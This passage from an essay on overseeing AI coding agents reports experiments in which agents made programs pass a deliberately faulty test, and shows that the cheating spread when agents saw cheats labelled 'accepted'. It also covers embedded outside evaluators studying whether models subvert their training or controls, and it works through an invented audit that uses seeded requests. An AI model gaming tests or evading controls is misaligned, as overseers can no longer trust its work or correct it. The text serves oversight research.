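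Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their programs to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program pass anyway.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

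Even an excellent reviewer offers limited protection if other agents can still read the rejected work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too.

The timing of a correction also mattered. Normally 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the decision. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after the work passes hidden tests.

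These results may not apply to every team of agents. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record.

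No person approved anything in these experiments, so we can only infer that a careless human approval would spread in the same way. That seems likely enough that an auditor who finds one wrong approval should search the log for later copies.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises, much as navigators sail with a ship to watch its bridge team. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, they depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of AI and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model from outside.

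Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded assessors can follow decisions, speak to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, but that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report. Navigational assessments were in a similar state before OCIMF published its guide in 2018.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

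The first report from this work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research rather than how well engineers supervise agents, but it shows what this kind of access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

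White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the redactions protect commercially sensitive information, but accepted that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work. MAIB's ship reports include the settings, times and distances that a reader needs to check the reasoning, whereas an outsider reading about a redacted assessment has to trust the assessor.

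OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in November 2026. Two of them differ a good deal in length and subject:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their training or the controls on them, including when OpenAI's own staff use them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
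- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but praises the choice of assessors.

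Staff will find it harder to keep up an act for four months than a ship's crew does for the usual two to five days. But an assessor with a narrow assignment can miss whatever is outside it, and watching engineers approve requests does not measure *d*. Assessors on site can arrange a seeded test with the company more easily than outsiders could.

### An illustrative audit of 400 requests a day

The following audit, with an invented team and results, combines the methods. Four engineers supervise coding agents, and each handles 100 permission requests a day. The audit lasts ten working days. The engineers know that it includes test requests but not when the tests will appear.

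**Settings check.** The auditor lists every rule that lets an agent act without asking. Two engineers let their agents run any Python script. In the previous month's log, 12 of the 40 actions that could have destroyed shared data ran under these rules, so no one could refuse them. If the same share of dangerous actions runs without approval, the team's overall *d* cannot exceed 70%, even if the engineers catch every dangerous request they see.

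**Log sample.** An engineer from another team rechecks 100 randomly chosen approvals against the changes the agents made, without reading the agents' summaries, and finds none wrong. With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than 3% of approvals are wrong, which could still mean almost 12 a day. The auditor therefore also has all 50 approvals of hard-to-undo actions rechecked, and two are wrong.

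The log also contains the approval times. Each engineer spends about 30 minutes a day on requests, or 18 seconds per request. A proper check takes two minutes, so an engineer has time to check only about 15 of the day's 100 requests. Unless the engineers can pick out the suspicious requests at a glance, this limits *d* to 15%.

**Seeded requests.** Each engineer sees one false request a day, ten in total. One would delete a folder unrelated to the task, another would send a file to an outside address, and others would change the live database instead of the test copy. If the engineer approves a false request, nothing runs. The screen then reveals the test and shows the agent's real request for a fresh decision.

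Vaid found that many agents copied a cheat even after an audit had reversed its acceptance. Withdrawing a seeded false request after someone has approved it may therefore not be enough if other agents have read it. As a precaution, the request should appear only on the reviewer's screen, not in any record that agents can read.

**Unaided explanation.** Once during the audit, the auditor picks an important approval from the past hour and asks the engineer to explain, without looking at the screen, what the command changed, why the task needed it, and how someone could undo it. Two engineers answer well and two cannot. One answer is too little to judge an engineer by, but it helps explain the other results. An engineer who misses the seeds and also cannot explain a real approval is probably not reading the requests.

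**Decision rule.** The team agrees on the rule before the audit starts, so that nobody can adjust it to the results:

- An engineer who catches nine or ten seeds and refuses no more than 5% of safe requests carries on as before.
- An engineer who catches six to eight receives ten more.
- An engineer who catches five or fewer stops approving hard-to-undo actions alone until the auditor knows why.
- An engineer who refuses more than 5% of safe requests goes through the refusals with the auditor, whatever the number of seeds caught.
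- If three or more engineers catch five or fewer, the team changes the job before it retrains anyone.
- Blanket permissions that reach shared data end immediately, whatever the other results.

With only ten seeds each, luck plays a part. The chances of each result are:

| Engineer's true *d* | Catches 9–10 | Catches 6–8 | Catches 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73.6% | 26.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 36.6% | 62.3% |
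| 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's experiment | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The rule seldom restricts good reviewers and almost never clears poor ones, but about a quarter of good reviewers need a second round.

In this example, the four engineers are given ten seeds each and catch two, one, three and one, for a total of seven out of 40, or 17.5%. This is close to the limit that the approval times implied. Counting the actions that bypassed the engineers, the team's overall *d* is about 0.7 × 17.5% = 12%. All four engineers fall in the lowest group, so under the rule the team should change the job. A replacement engineer would have the same 100 requests and the same half hour.

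### Whether people can oversee agents at this volume

Some people would conclude that the team should give up on human approval. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues that approval fatigue has stopped human approval from being a meaningful safety control. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers define a fuel injection pump's limits in advance because it works too quickly for a person to supervise. On this view, auditing human reviewers can only keep confirming that they miss most errors.

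Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If its staff performed like Anthropic's testers, they would let 86 of the dangerous ones through, while the automated check would let 11 through. If the same people also clicked through everything the check had allowed, they would stop roughly one more dangerous action every two days.

An automated check still needs people to decide what it may allow, test it with known errors and handle the cases it cannot settle. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The programmer and blogger Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

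Those who want to keep human approval reply that people should make fewer, more important decisions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automated check for all his coding, often with three or four sessions open at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's proposed code for him, he switches back to manual mode and looks at each review before it goes out, because a mistake there would affect other teams.

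This is a sensible division of work, but reducing the number of requests may not be enough. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, which suggests that fatigue was not the only problem. Reviewers probably also need more time for each decision, a clear view of what will change and reason to expect that their answer matters. Plans may provide more of this than single commands do, which would fit the higher rejection rate for plans.

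With fewer decisions to make, the illustrative team would also need longer to audit itself. If an automated check handled the routine work, each engineer might have ten requests a day, and proper checks would take 20 minutes. At a seeding rate of 1%, each engineer would see one false request every ten working days, so collecting ten results per person would take 100 working days. Seeding more often would teach the engineers to expect errors.

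The auditor would have to rely more on other methods. A second engineer could recheck ten of the team's 40 daily decisions in about 20 minutes, and the team could hold occasional exercises on copies of old projects.

Langer and colleagues suggest comparing oversight designs, and Anthropic's experiment could serve as a template. Researchers could give half the reviewers a long series of single commands and the other half a few plans, plant the same dangerous step in both, and count how many people in each group reject it.
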